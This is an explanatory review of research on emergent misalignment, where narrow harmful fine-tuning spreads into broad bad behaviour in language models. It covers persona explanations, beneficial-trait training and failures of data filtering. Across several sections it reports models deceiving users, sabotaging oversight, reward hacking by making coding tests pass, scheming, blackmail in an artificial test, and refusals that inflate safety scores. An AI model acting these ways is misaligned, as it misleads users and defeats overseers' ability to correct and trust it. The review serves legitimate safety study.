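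No single fact identifies Hitler, since many people like Wagner, but hardly anyone else fits all 90. The model seems to have combined the facts into one character and then behaved like that character in ways that weren't in the data. Of these fine-tuning results, this one is the closest to learning from few examples. But the researchers chose the 90 facts to point to one notorious person, and a user's corrections rarely point so clearly to anyone.

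Training on odd but harmless data can also have some effect. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) repeated two earlier experiments with Llama-3.1-8B. One dataset expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and the other contained harmless toilet humour. After training on the first, 5.88% of the model's coherent answers counted as misaligned, and after training on the second, 4.52% did. A similarly low rate after training on harmful data might therefore be partly due to the data's strangeness rather than its harmfulness.

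### Models that learn to cheat

All these fine-tuning experiments gave the model finished replies to imitate, but reinforcement learning can have the same effect without them. Wang and colleagues used a grader that rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong advice or insecure code, and training in many of these areas made the model broadly misaligned. A score, like a bare verdict, carries little information, so the model can hardly have learned the broad behaviour from scores alone. The researchers suggest that training may have drawn on something the model had already learned, which is another possible case of selection.

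A faulty scoring system can reward bad advice by accident, though nobody would normally do so on purpose. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model might make the tests pass without fixing the program.

Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real coding problems. It scored 0% on their test of broad misalignment but became more likely to deceive users, invent facts and sabotage oversight. These behaviours are more like cheating than advising someone to rob a bank is, so the spillover was narrower than from training on deliberately bad advice.

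In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that training that involved reward hacking, in the kind of reinforcement learning Anthropic uses for its own models, led to general misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues point out that some of the misalignment remained after further training with human feedback, but only in certain contexts. A developer who tested the model only in ordinary conversations could therefore have concluded that the problem was gone.

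The same risk applies to corrections if a system turns them into rewards. A user who approves a report because it looks finished may reward an assistant for hiding what it left out. These experiments used much longer training, so they don't show that a few such approvals would cause broader dishonesty.

### A dispute over the concept

Nature's referees disagreed about whether emergent misalignment is a new phenomenon. One asked how it differs from goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that works during training but turns out to differ from the intended one in new situations. Almost any harmful goal learned this way could count as emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues agreed that the two are related and that their exact relationship is unclear, but argued that their models don't seem to pursue a goal. In one test, the models behaved much the same whether the prompt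 offered them points or threatened to take points away.

This referee accepted the reply and recommended publication. Another referee remained doubtful and wrote that the model "just infers a latent objective during training". The researchers answered that the harmful answers were too varied to serve one objective, and that later studies had linked them to traits of a persona. They added that it is controversial whether language models have goals at all. The disagreement is thus partly about what counts as a goal, and more examples of harmful answers are unlikely to settle it.

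The doubtful referee also thought the result unsurprising, because earlier research had found a single direction in models' internal activity that controls whether they refuse requests, and narrow training could have disabled it. The researchers had a better answer to this objection. The insecure-code models usually still refused harmful requests but gave harmful answers to innocent ones, while the models trained to comply with harmful requests did roughly the reverse.

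The same referee proposed replacing the name "emergent misalignment" with "narrow-to-wide misalignment", since "emergent" has a different meaning in the study of complex systems. Betley and colleagues kept the name because AI researchers use "emergent" for abilities that appear only in larger models. Schreiber and Goldstein's results support that choice, because the effect was consistent only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. In a later comparison of eight models with at most 70 billion parameters, the effect had no clear relationship with size.

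### An uneven effect

The usual test questions make the effect look stronger than it is on average. Betley and colleagues chose the eight questions because they produced interesting answers. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on those questions, but only 6% of the time on 48 others that the researchers had fixed in advance. A referee pointed out that the rate for the other models was about 3% or less. The researchers replied that GPT-4.1 had a much higher rate on these questions, and that they wanted to show that the effect exists, not to measure it exactly.

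*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also found that the eight questions almost always produced the most misalignment in their original wording. When Gupta and colleagues scored the same answers with different judges and cut-offs, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

Some of the unevenness is predictable. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, recorded a model's internal activity for each test prompt before the harmful training. They measured how far that activity was from the average for the training prompts, then trained the model and scored its answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the training data led to more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Without the harmful training, the correlation was only −0.07.

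The format of the training data also mattered. The researchers rewrote bad advice as code and insecure code as advice while keeping the content the same. Training on the rewritten data caused 52.5% less misalignment on average. Rewriting insecure code as advice reduced misalignment even though the advice format looked more like the test questions, so similarity of format can't explain every result.

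The effect therefore extends well beyond the trained task, but its strength varies. If corrections spread in a similar way, a fault trained into emails would probably show up in letters sooner than in spreadsheets. None of these studies tested that with ordinary preferences.

### Different kinds of harm behind one score

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, replace the single misalignment rate with separate scores for eight kinds of behaviour. These include deception, discrimination, flattery (sycophancy), made-up facts and dangerous content. Their benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 test items and leaves out those that belong to the same subject as the training data. For each kind of behaviour, it measures

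Δ = (rate after training − rate before training) / (1 − rate before training)

Δ is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if the model now always shows the behaviour. For example, if a model deceived users in 20% of cases before training and 60% afterwards, Δ would be 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. Dividing by the largest possible increase, 0.8 in this case, lets readers compare behaviours that were common before training with ones that were rare.

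The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets. A model's misalignment rate on the usual eight questions had a correlation of 0.84 with the average of its scores for separate kinds of behaviour. The rate was therefore a fair measure of how much a model had changed overall, but a poor measure of which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of behaviour, most often deception.

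Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code, for example, produced a rate of 0% on the usual questions but raised the discrimination score by 0.18. Training on wrong maths answers also produced a rate of 0% but raised the deception score by 0.31. A developer who relied on the usual questions would have concluded that neither dataset caused any spillover.

Some of these changes may reflect lost ability instead of a new tendency to cause harm. Ministral-3-14B had the largest average change, 0.57, but its scores on general ability tests also fell by 6.7 percentage points, and a less capable model will invent more facts. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, possibly because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture untouched. Some of the differences between models in EMERGE could also be due to chance, because each combination of model and dataset had only one training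 run. Schreiber and Goldstein had found three models in which the effect was significant in one run but not in the other.

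## Why models learn the broad lesson instead of the narrow one

A model trained on the 6,000 flawed programs could learn only to write insecure code, or it could learn to harm people in general. Both the narrow lesson and the broad one fit the programs perfectly, so fit alone doesn't explain why training so often leads to the broad one.

The size principle might seem to favour the narrow lesson. If an assistant wanted to do harm everywhere, it would be a huge coincidence for all 6,000 examples to concern code. But supervised fine-tuning normally trains a model to predict only the replies, not the requests. Given a request for code, both lessons make the same insecure reply equally probable:

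P(reply | request, narrow lesson) = P(reply | request, broad lesson)

Both lessons fit each example equally well, so if training works roughly like Bayes' rule, even 6,000 examples leave the odds between them unchanged. Something other than fit must then favour the broad lesson. Researchers have suggested that the broad lesson is easier to learn, that training selects a persona, that training ties the new behaviour to features all prompts share, and that training ties it to whatever separates one group of examples from another.

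### An easier solution

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) trained models to give harmful answers in one subject while penalising changes elsewhere. This kind of training minimises the sum of two terms:

loss on the harmful examples + β × change on other prompts

The loss measures how badly the model predicts the training replies. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the probabilities the model gives to possible replies have moved from their original values, and it is 0 if none have changed. β sets the weight of this penalty. When β is 0, this is ordinary fine-tuning, while a large β pushes the model to confine the harm to the one subject.

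A narrow solution therefore exists, but ordinary training tends not to find it. Soligo and colleagues compared the narrow and general solutions for efficiency and stability. Roughly, an efficient solution fits the examples well without changing the model much, and a stable one still fits them after a small disturbance. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, the result shows that the general solution is much easier to reach.

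That study also looked for a narrow solution without a penalty. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice and varied the learning schedule, which controls how large each adjustment to the weights is as training proceeds. They looked for a run that fitted the training data better than another run and was also clearly better aligned. Some differences in alignment reached about 17 points on a 100-point scale with 24 test questions, but they shrank to between 2 and 5 points with more than 200. In most other combinations of model and data, lower training loss also went with more misalignment.

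This search covered one model and one dataset, so another method might still find a narrow solution. Still, it suggests that the model didn't learn the broad lesson just because of one badly chosen schedule.

However, models don't necessarily learn the easier solution faster. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, models learned most of the coding task before they became misaligned. When the researchers repeated the work with medical data, stopping training early prevented a spread to untruthful answers in 67% of cases. A model may learn the narrow task first and then move towards the general solution because that lowers the loss a little further.

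This explanation also doesn't account for why a change that affects thousands of unrelated answers should be easier to learn than one that affects only code. One possible reason is that the model already contains something that produces many kinds of bad behaviour at once, so training only has to strengthen it.

### A character the model already knows

Wang and colleagues looked for that something inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. The search had four steps:

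1. They recorded GPT-4o's activity on the same test questions before and after fine-tuning on bad advice.
2. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 whose activity had increased strongly.
3. They artificially strengthened each of these features in the original GPT-4o to see whether it caused misalignment.
4. They weakened the most effective ones in the misaligned models to see whether the misalignment went away.

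Strengthening any one of ten features made the original model misaligned, and weakening them suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The researchers limited the strength of these changes so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent.

The most effective feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. When they strengthened it, GPT-4o answered like a comically evil character. The increase in its activity also distinguished every misaligned model from every aligned one in their main comparison. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

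Training on obviously wrong advice tended to activate features for sarcasm, while training on subtly wrong advice tended to activate one for understatement. Models trained on the obviously wrong advice also gave more absurd or satirical answers. People might draw similar conclusions, since obviously wrong advice looks like a joke, while subtly wrong advice looks like someone playing down a risk.

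Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many personas from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad replies strengthens a bad persona, because a stronger bad persona makes those replies more probable. The persona's other habits then appear in unrelated answers.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and other adjustments brought misaligned models close to their original rates of misalignment. The researchers searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. By contrast, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports only limited evidence for stable internal signs of emergent misalignment.

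### Training as evidence about the assistant

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) turns the idea into a general account of how assistants learn. During its original training, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters. Later training shapes one of them, the Assistant, whose replies the user sees. On this account, each training example should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that request.

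Pretraining supplies the prior that the fine-tuning examples lack. Suppose that, before fine-tuning, a character who harms people in general is ten times as probable as one who harms them only through code. Both characters are equally likely to write the insecure programs, so the broad one is still ten times as probable afterwards. The ratio is invented, but web text probably does contain more characters who are harmful in general than characters who are kind except when they sabotage software.

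The account also explains surprising results that involve no harm. A model trained to give old-fashioned names when asked about birds began to behave as if it lived in the 19th century, and said that the United States had 38 states. A person who used those names would probably have lived when there were 38. In another experiment, a model was trained on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to act as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

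In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether this kind of structure exists before the harmful training and whether the training needs it. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B read the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as careful. Because the answers were the same, the difference in the model's activity mainly reflected who was supposed to be speaking.

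This difference was similar across four subjects, including code. On a scale where 1 means identical, the overlap averaged 0.513, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions. Nadaf then intervened on the activity in two ways:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on bad advice | 27.7% |
| The same training with the reckless-speaker activity removed | 0.0% |
| The same training with random activity removed | 27.5% |
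| No harmful training, with the reckless-speaker activity added | Up to 45.4% |

These results are strong evidence that the persona activity can cause broad misalignment. But the model also stopped giving bad advice in the subject it was trained on, so the results don't show that removing the activity leaves a narrow lesson in place. The intervention may have prevented the model from learning to give bad advice at all. Removing the same activity after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, so something else in the model may cause some of it, or removal may work less well after training. All these results come from one model.

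### Problems for the persona explanation

Li and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with models that they told to act evil or showed eight evil answers. The fine-tuned models again gave more harmful answers to prompts that produced internal activity closer to that of the training data. The average correlation between distance from the training data and harm was −0.745 for the fine-tuned models, −0.082 for models told to be evil, and +0.429 for models shown evil answers. This suggests that fine-tuning did not simply switch the models to an evil character, which one might expect to behave badly whatever the subject.

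Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning doesn't install a general evil persona, but the models behind their averages differed widely. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the correlation was almost the same for the evil instruction (−0.663) and fine-tuning (−0.645). A persona could also be partial or tied to certain situations, just as a person can be dishonest at work and kind at home.

Training on different kinds of bad data doesn't always produce the same internal changes. In Olmo, the directions associated with misalignment were similar after training on bad medical and bad financial advice, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The medical and insecure-code directions had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's direction from that model reduced its misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead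 raised it to 15.28%. Several different bad personas could explain this, but a single shared "evil" direction can't.

Harmless but odd data is another difficulty. About 5% of answers were misaligned after training on unpopular tastes and toilet humour. Gupta and colleagues point out that another team got only 4.01% after training on insecure code. It is hard to see why liking out-of-tune recorder solos would suggest malice. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, training on chemistry answers caused some broad misalignment even when human readers had voted those answers the best, although the worst-rated answers caused more.

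Some of this may be forgetting, in which any new training weakens earlier safety training, but the effect also appears in models that never had safety training. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training on a character changed behaviour across many settings while preserving general abilities, which doesn't look like simple damage.

The persona explanation can be hard to disprove. When an assistant does something no human-like character would do, such as answering "no" when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8 and then correcting itself, Marks and colleagues suggest that the model is trying to portray a character but doing it badly. That may be right, but the same explanation could be used to dismiss many failed predictions. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona explanation covers, and they think a strict version, in which all fine-tuning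 works like updating on evidence, is too strong.

### Features that all prompts share

A change can also spread without any character being involved, if it becomes attached to something present in every prompt. Chat software puts markers around each message to show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) proposed the "piggyback" hypothesis, that the harmful change spreads by attaching to such shared parts of the input. If a model learns to behave badly after the marker that opens its turn, and not only after a request for code, it will behave badly in every conversation, because every conversation contains that marker.

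This fits the earlier finding that reckless advice spread much further when Gemini saw it as an assistant's previous answers than as excerpts from documents. But a persona could also explain that finding, because an assistant's own answers are better evidence of its character than documents it reads.

The kind of task, among other shared features, could matter too. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarising) and fine-tuned a model on bad answers from one combination at a time. Misalignment spread more strongly to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. It also spread easily between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do.

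If ordinary corrections spread in the same way, a fault trained into medical advice would show up in financial advice sooner than in a summary of a medical article. Good habits might spread this way too, but Askin and colleagues' main test concerned harmful ones.

The researchers also built a small artificial setting with no people or moral choices. Each prompt was a sequence of symbols, and each task had two acceptable answers, such as the last item or the first. They arbitrarily called one "aligned" and the other "misaligned". They trained a small model to give the aligned answers everywhere, then trained it to give the misaligned ones for a single combination of task and subject. The misaligned answers still spread to other combinations, and again they spread more to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same subject.

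Spillover happened in this world even though it has no villain to imitate, so spillover doesn't require a persona. Personas may still matter in large models trained on human text, which have far more shared structure to draw on. Among six tasks, misalignment spread more widely from those the model had already learned well before the harmful training.

#### What prompts have in common inside the model

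*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment* examines shared features more directly. The researchers measured how fine-tuning shifted a model's internal activity on the training prompts and extracted the main directions of those shifts. They then reconstructed the shift on each unrelated test prompt using only those directions. With 128 directions, the reconstructions had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9 with the true shifts. Harmful training therefore changed the model's internal response to training and test prompts in similar ways.

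Prompts that already overlapped more with the training prompts shifted in more similar ways. Overlap at the prompt's last token explained about 84% of the variation in one layer, compared with about 3% for random directions, but only 26% in a later layer. These figures come from three combinations of Qwen models and data.

Activity on a test prompt before the harmful training also explained 20% to 50% of the variation in how well aligned the answers were afterwards. The effect thus depends partly on what the original model already associates with a question and partly on what the new data adds.

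Small changes at the end of a prompt can greatly change a model's harm score. Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of the eight usual questions, which left the meaning largely unchanged. Across versions of the same question, the spread in harm scores averaged between 51.5 and 74.1 points out of 100, depending on the model and training data. If only the question's meaning mattered, we would not expect such large differences.

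#### Which words in a reply carry the change

The shared features may be in the replies as well as the prompts. *TAME* (Masud and Parvez, 2026) scored every token (a word or part of a word) in 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice by how much fine-tuning had raised its probability. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about a third of the total increase.

In a Llama model, medical terms were rare among the highest-scoring tokens. Words that expressed unjustified certainty, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe", were more than twice as common among those tokens as in the data overall. Those words fit advice on almost any subject, which could help the habit spread beyond medicine.

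Masud and Parvez then fine-tuned small new models on the same text but excluded the top 40% of tokens from the loss. Those tokens stayed in the input, but the models weren't trained to produce them. Misalignment fell from 8.6% to 0.4% in a Llama model and from 4.5% to 0.1% in a Qwen model. Excluding the same number of random tokens didn't cause a similar drop.

The models also had the most to learn from the selected tokens, so leaving those out weakened training more than leaving out random tokens did. In the Qwen model, most of the apparent link with certainty disappeared after the researchers controlled for how surprising each word was. The experiment shows that a minority of the tokens accounts for the effect, but not that overconfidence causes it.

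The security-class experiment is the main problem for an explanation based only on chat markers, because stating an innocent purpose changed the outcome while the markers stayed the same. A shared-features explanation would require that part of the change from training became tied to the words about a class.

### Credit goes to what separates the examples

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple statistical model to show how linking a behaviour to one part of a prompt can weaken its link to another. It considers data in which an unusual behaviour always occurs with both a task and a cue, such as a name. The data can't show which of the two is responsible, so how strongly the model links the behaviour to each depends on which is easier for it to use.

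Suppose a user edits 100 emails to the boss to make them formal. "Email" is the task and "boss" is the cue. The model predicts how formal a message should be by adding two weights, t if the message is an email and u if it goes to the boss. A formal message scores 1 and an informal one scores 0. Suppose the user also approves m informal emails to friends. Ridge regression, which fits data while keeping the weights small, chooses t and u to minimise

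100(1 − t − u)² + m·t² + t² + 30u²

The first term is the error on the emails to the boss, and the second is the error on those to friends. The last two terms penalise large weights. The penalty is heavier for u because a task affects much of a prompt's content and format, while a cue may be a single word. The model would have to react very strongly to that word to get the same result. The penalties of 1 and 30 are made up for this example.

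| Informal emails to friends | Predicted formality of an email to a friend | Predicted formality of a chat message to the boss | Predicted formality of an email to the boss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

When the only examples are formal emails to the boss, the model associates formality almost entirely with the email format. It then writes formal emails to friends and informal chat messages to the boss, which is probably the reverse of what the user wants. Adding informal emails to the examples shows that the email format doesn't make a message formal, so the model associates formality with the boss instead.

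Clarke and colleagues give a general formula for the credit that goes to the cue:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + q·m))

Here n is the number of examples with the behaviour, m is the number of contrasting examples, and a and c are the penalties on the task and the cue. The similarity between the two sets' tasks is q, which ranges from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With no contrasting examples, L can't exceed a/(a + c), which is 1/31 in the email case, however many edited emails to the boss there are. Adding contrasting examples from an unrelated task wouldn't help either, because q would be 0.

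Psychologists have long known of a similar effect in animal learning. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, an animal that already links one signal with food learns little about a second signal that always appears with the first. If the first signal then appears without food, its link to food weakens and the second signal's link can grow stronger.

Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained language models on harmless data. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer with old bird names whenever the user had a particular name. This training alone rarely produced the 19th-century character in other conversations. After the researchers added current bird names for users with other names, the character appeared in 71.9% of answers to the first user and rarely in answers to anyone else. The pattern also appeared in a small image classifier, which has no personas.

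This account can explain why GPT-4o, when trained on insecure code mixed with ordinary conversations, behaved well on the usual questions but badly when asked to answer in the format of Python code. In the ordinary conversations, the assistant replied without causing harm, so training linked harm to the code format. Without those conversations, every assistant reply in the data was code, so training could link harm to assistant replies in general.

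*An Emergent Mirage* may describe another case. Misaligned models seemed to stop misbehaving almost at once after a few good examples, largely because the good and bad replies differed in length. The models may have linked the bad behaviour to replies of a certain length instead of unlearning it.

The regression is only a rough explanation. It doesn't explain why models sometimes learned a cue from a large enough set of examples without any contrasting ones, or why the choice of training algorithm mattered. It also takes as given which features are easy to use, which is much of what needs explaining about broad misalignment.

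### Which explanations can be true together

Most of these explanations are compatible. The broad solution could be easier because the model already has a suitable persona. The Assistant is present in every conversation, so its character could also be one of the features all prompts share. The regression would then describe when training links the learned behavior to that character and when it links it to a more specific feature, such as Python code.

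The real disagreement is over whether the spread depends on what the examples imply about a speaker. Nadaf contrasts an inference account, in which the model revises its idea of who is speaking, with an accumulation account, in which the weights that serve the narrow task happen to affect other behaviour too. The two lead to different predictions:

| Test | If the model infers a character | If the spread is a by-product of shared weights | Result so far |
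|---|---|---|---|
| Use data without any characters | No spread | Spread | Spread in Askin and colleagues' artificial world |
| Keep the bad replies but state an innocent purpose | Much less spread | Little difference, unless the new words take the credit | Much less in GPT-4o, but no reduction in Nadaf's model |
| Remove the reckless-speaker activity during training | No spread | Spread by other routes | No spread in Nadaf's model, which didn't learn the narrow behaviour either |
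| Divide the same amount of bad data among four subjects | More spread | No extra spread | Slightly more on one internal measure, unclear in the answers |

The result of the second test depended on the measurement. In Nadaf's model, the first training step on insecure code shifted the probabilities towards misaligned answers slightly more than a step on the same code with an educational purpose. After 375 steps, however, the models trained on ordinary insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The educational purpose reduced the shift at the first step, as the inference account predicts, but it did not reduce misaligned answers at the end of training.

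The fourth test comes closest to comparing narrow and varied corrections. If the same bad habit appears in medicine, finance, sport and code, a character that has the habit everywhere explains it better than four separate faults. In Nadaf's model, training on all four subjects raised the probability of misaligned answers more than combining four separately trained changes did. But the result reversed under a fuller measure that also counted changes in the probability of good answers. The model gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time after training on four subjects and an average of 15.4% of the time after training on one, but this difference could be due to chance.

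Changing the chat markers between training and testing would better distinguish the piggyback hypothesis from the persona account. The learned behaviour should weaken under the new markers if training tied it to the old ones, but it should persist if training changed the Assistant's character, as long as the model still recognises that the Assistant is speaking. Comparing results from different studies is a poor substitute because, as Domingues and colleagues point out, the studies differ in their models, data and training settings.

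## Whether good behaviour spreads from narrow training too

Most explanations of why a narrow fault spreads also apply to good behaviour. If training on bad medical advice can strengthen a harmful character in a model, rewarding careful medical advice might strengthen a conscientious one, and the model might then write code more carefully too. People who correct a model similarly hope that one correction will improve its other work.

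### Two models that differed in 5% of their training

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They trained two copies of a model by reinforcement learning, with equal computation. One copy trained only on a standard mix of tasks. For the other, they replaced 5% of the mix with conversations in which the model was rewarded for showing "beneficial traits".

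A language model wrote these conversations from a description of a trait and a description of a field, such as law, education or health. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response. There were 12 fields and 15 traits, including these:

- Truthfulness means making the strongest claim that the evidence supports, and no stronger.
- Metacognitive transparency means showing assumptions, doubts and self-corrections so that a person can check them.
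- Corrigibility means asking what the user intends and accepting correction or shutdown.
- Downside-aware planning means spotting serious risks early and preferring steps that people can undo, for example by installing a risky firmware update in stages.
- Universalizable fairness means applying standards that would still look fair if the people involved swapped places.

The copy with the extra training scored 0.607 on new conversations that tested seven of the traits, and the standard copy scored 0.406. This was expected, because the training had rewarded those traits directly. The more important test used 53 evaluations that other teams had built separately from the training data. Some measure whether a model lies, cheats on coding tasks or carries out harmful requests, and others measure the quality of its advice on physical and mental health.

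The copy trained on the traits did better on 44 of the 53 evaluations, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons, 30 of the gains and three losses were statistically significant. The copy did better on 14 of the 16 evaluations that used data from real users' conversations, but the average gain there was only 3.6 points.

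The conversations alone didn't cause the improvement. When the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following, the model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations. Rewarding the traits had improved its results on seven of them.

### From health to code

In the narrowest version of the experiment, the 5% consisted entirely of conversations about health. The model still did better than the standard copy on 17 of 19 evaluations, by an average of 11.3 points. The table shows four evaluations unrelated to health. Higher scores mean better behaviour.

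| Evaluation | Standard training | With health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 13.6% | 40.0% |
| Not being deceptive in its written reasoning | 59.5% | 66.3% |
| Questions about alignment | 94.0% | 98.3% |
| General misalignment | 84.0% | 87.7% |

The last difference could be due to chance. The researchers also tried the reverse, leaving out all conversations about health and science, and the model still improved on evaluations of health advice.

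These results show that good behaviour can spread from narrow data, but they are weak evidence of what a few examples can do. Even 5% of a reinforcement learning run is far more than a handful of corrections, and most corrections don't come with written criteria.

Jagadeesh and colleagues suspect that the evaluations partly measure the same underlying tendencies, so that a model trained to be honest about medicine also becomes more honest about code. They compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 evaluations and found some support for this. A single component explained 28.2% of the variation in scores, while chance would normally produce 15.3% to 20.8%. But the average correlation between two evaluations was only 0.107, so a good score on one is weak evidence of a good score on another.

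### How much of the gain came from refusing

A model can do well on many safety tests by refusing to answer. The copy trained on the traits refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the standard copy. In everyday conversations, its refusal rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7%.

To check whether refusals explained the gains, the researchers compared only cases where neither copy had refused. The copy trained on the traits still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, with an average gain of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. But seven of the 20 measured traits the training had rewarded, and the average gain on the other 13 was about 0.06. The gain was large on the test for cheating on impossible coding tasks (0.218) but almost zero on the tests for scheming (0.002) and deceptive reasoning (−0.003). More frequent refusals may therefore explain much of the improvement on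 the last two when refusals are counted.

### Resistance to harmful prompts and training

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether the good behaviour lasted when someone tried to change it. They began conversations with an instruction to behave in a certain way and measured the average score on five evaluations of physical and mental health advice.

| Instruction | Standard copy | Copy trained on the traits |
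|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Give misleading medical advice | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Give prohibited answers about mental health | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Give careful medical advice | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The harmful instructions had much less effect on the copy trained on the traits, while the helpful one improved both copies about equally. That is reassuring, because a model that resisted all instructions would also resist corrections. But the helpful instruction called for the kind of behaviour the training had already rewarded. A harder test would be a reasonable request that goes against the training, such as a user asking for fewer caveats.

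The researchers then fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, which had caused broad misalignment in earlier experiments. On three evaluations outside health, the score of the model trained on the traits fell by an average of 0.10, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not had any reinforcement learning. On two health evaluations, the falls were closer, at 0.26 for the first model and 0.33 for the second. This comparison is less informative than the others because the protection might come from reinforcement learning in general.

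### A replication on open models

OpenAI has not published the details of its training data, so Samyani and Jozdien built their own for a December 2026 replication, *Beneficial Trait RL*. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, for 100 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 16 attempts at each prompt, or 51,200 attempts in total.

The core results held on this model. It showed more of the traits in fields it had not been trained on, did better on alignment benchmarks and became more resistant to harmful persona prompts. But the results were much weaker on other models, including Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small.

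Samyani and Jozdien suggest two main reasons. Their synthetic data may not have been good enough to improve these models, in which case better data should restore the effect. Newer models may also already behave so well that they have little room to improve, in which case the gains should be larger on evaluations where they still do badly. Something in OpenAI's training may also contribute to the effect, since the clear successes in both studies came from OpenAI models.

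### Reversing misalignment with a few good examples

A small number of good examples can also undo emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues made GPT-4o misaligned by training it on 6,000 insecure programs, then fine-tuned it on secure ones. After about 120 secure programs, only 0.1% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned, and that was a single ambiguous answer. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned after 140 examples.

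The researchers then tested a wider range of bad behaviour. All of it became less common, but some kinds had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps, or 720 examples. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The health advice seems to have suppressed the spread of bad behaviour beyond coding more than it suppressed the insecure coding.

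Later work gives more reason to doubt that such a repair is complete. The quick cures in *An Emergent Mirage* had much to do with the length of the replies, and some of the misalignment that MacDiarmid and colleagues produced survived further training. Neither result shows how much misalignment remained in the repaired GPT-4o. To find out, researchers would have to make the test questions resemble the harmful training, for example by asking it to answer as Python code.

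### Why deleting bad examples often fails

A developer could delete the bad examples before training instead of repairing the model afterwards, but in June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* reported that this often has surprisingly little effect. Filtering had seemed promising for Google's Gemini models because Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* traced most of their safety-relevant behaviour to original training and supervised fine-tuning, not to reinforcement learning.

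The researchers studied two odd behaviours, among others. Gemini sometimes doubts that the year is 2026 when it reads a document with that date, and it sometimes resorts to blackmail in a highly artificial test scenario. They fine-tuned an early version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts taken from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. Both behaviours appeared when a newer Gemini model had written the replies, but largely disappeared when other models had written replies to the same prompts.

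A small part of the data was decisive. For the date confusion, it was the 734 prompts where a reply mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where a reply involved roleplay. The researchers treated these prompts in different ways and kept Gemini's replies to all the others.

| What they did with the selected prompts | Result |
|---|---|
| Kept Gemini's replies | The behaviour appeared |
| Deleted the prompts and their replies | Almost no change |
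| Used another model's replies | The behaviour disappeared |

Deleting the examples leaves the model to infer from the remaining replies how to handle such cases. Replacing them shows the model what to do. Google DeepMind could not determine whether the remaining replies imply a whole character or just contain milder versions of the same behaviour. Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from unrelated data such as lists of numbers, is an unlikely explanation. Research published by Anthropic found that it happens only when both models share the same base model, and these two had different base models.

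Replacement didn't work for everything. Gemini also tends to express distress when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong, and this tendency depended more on the choice of prompts than on which model wrote the replies.

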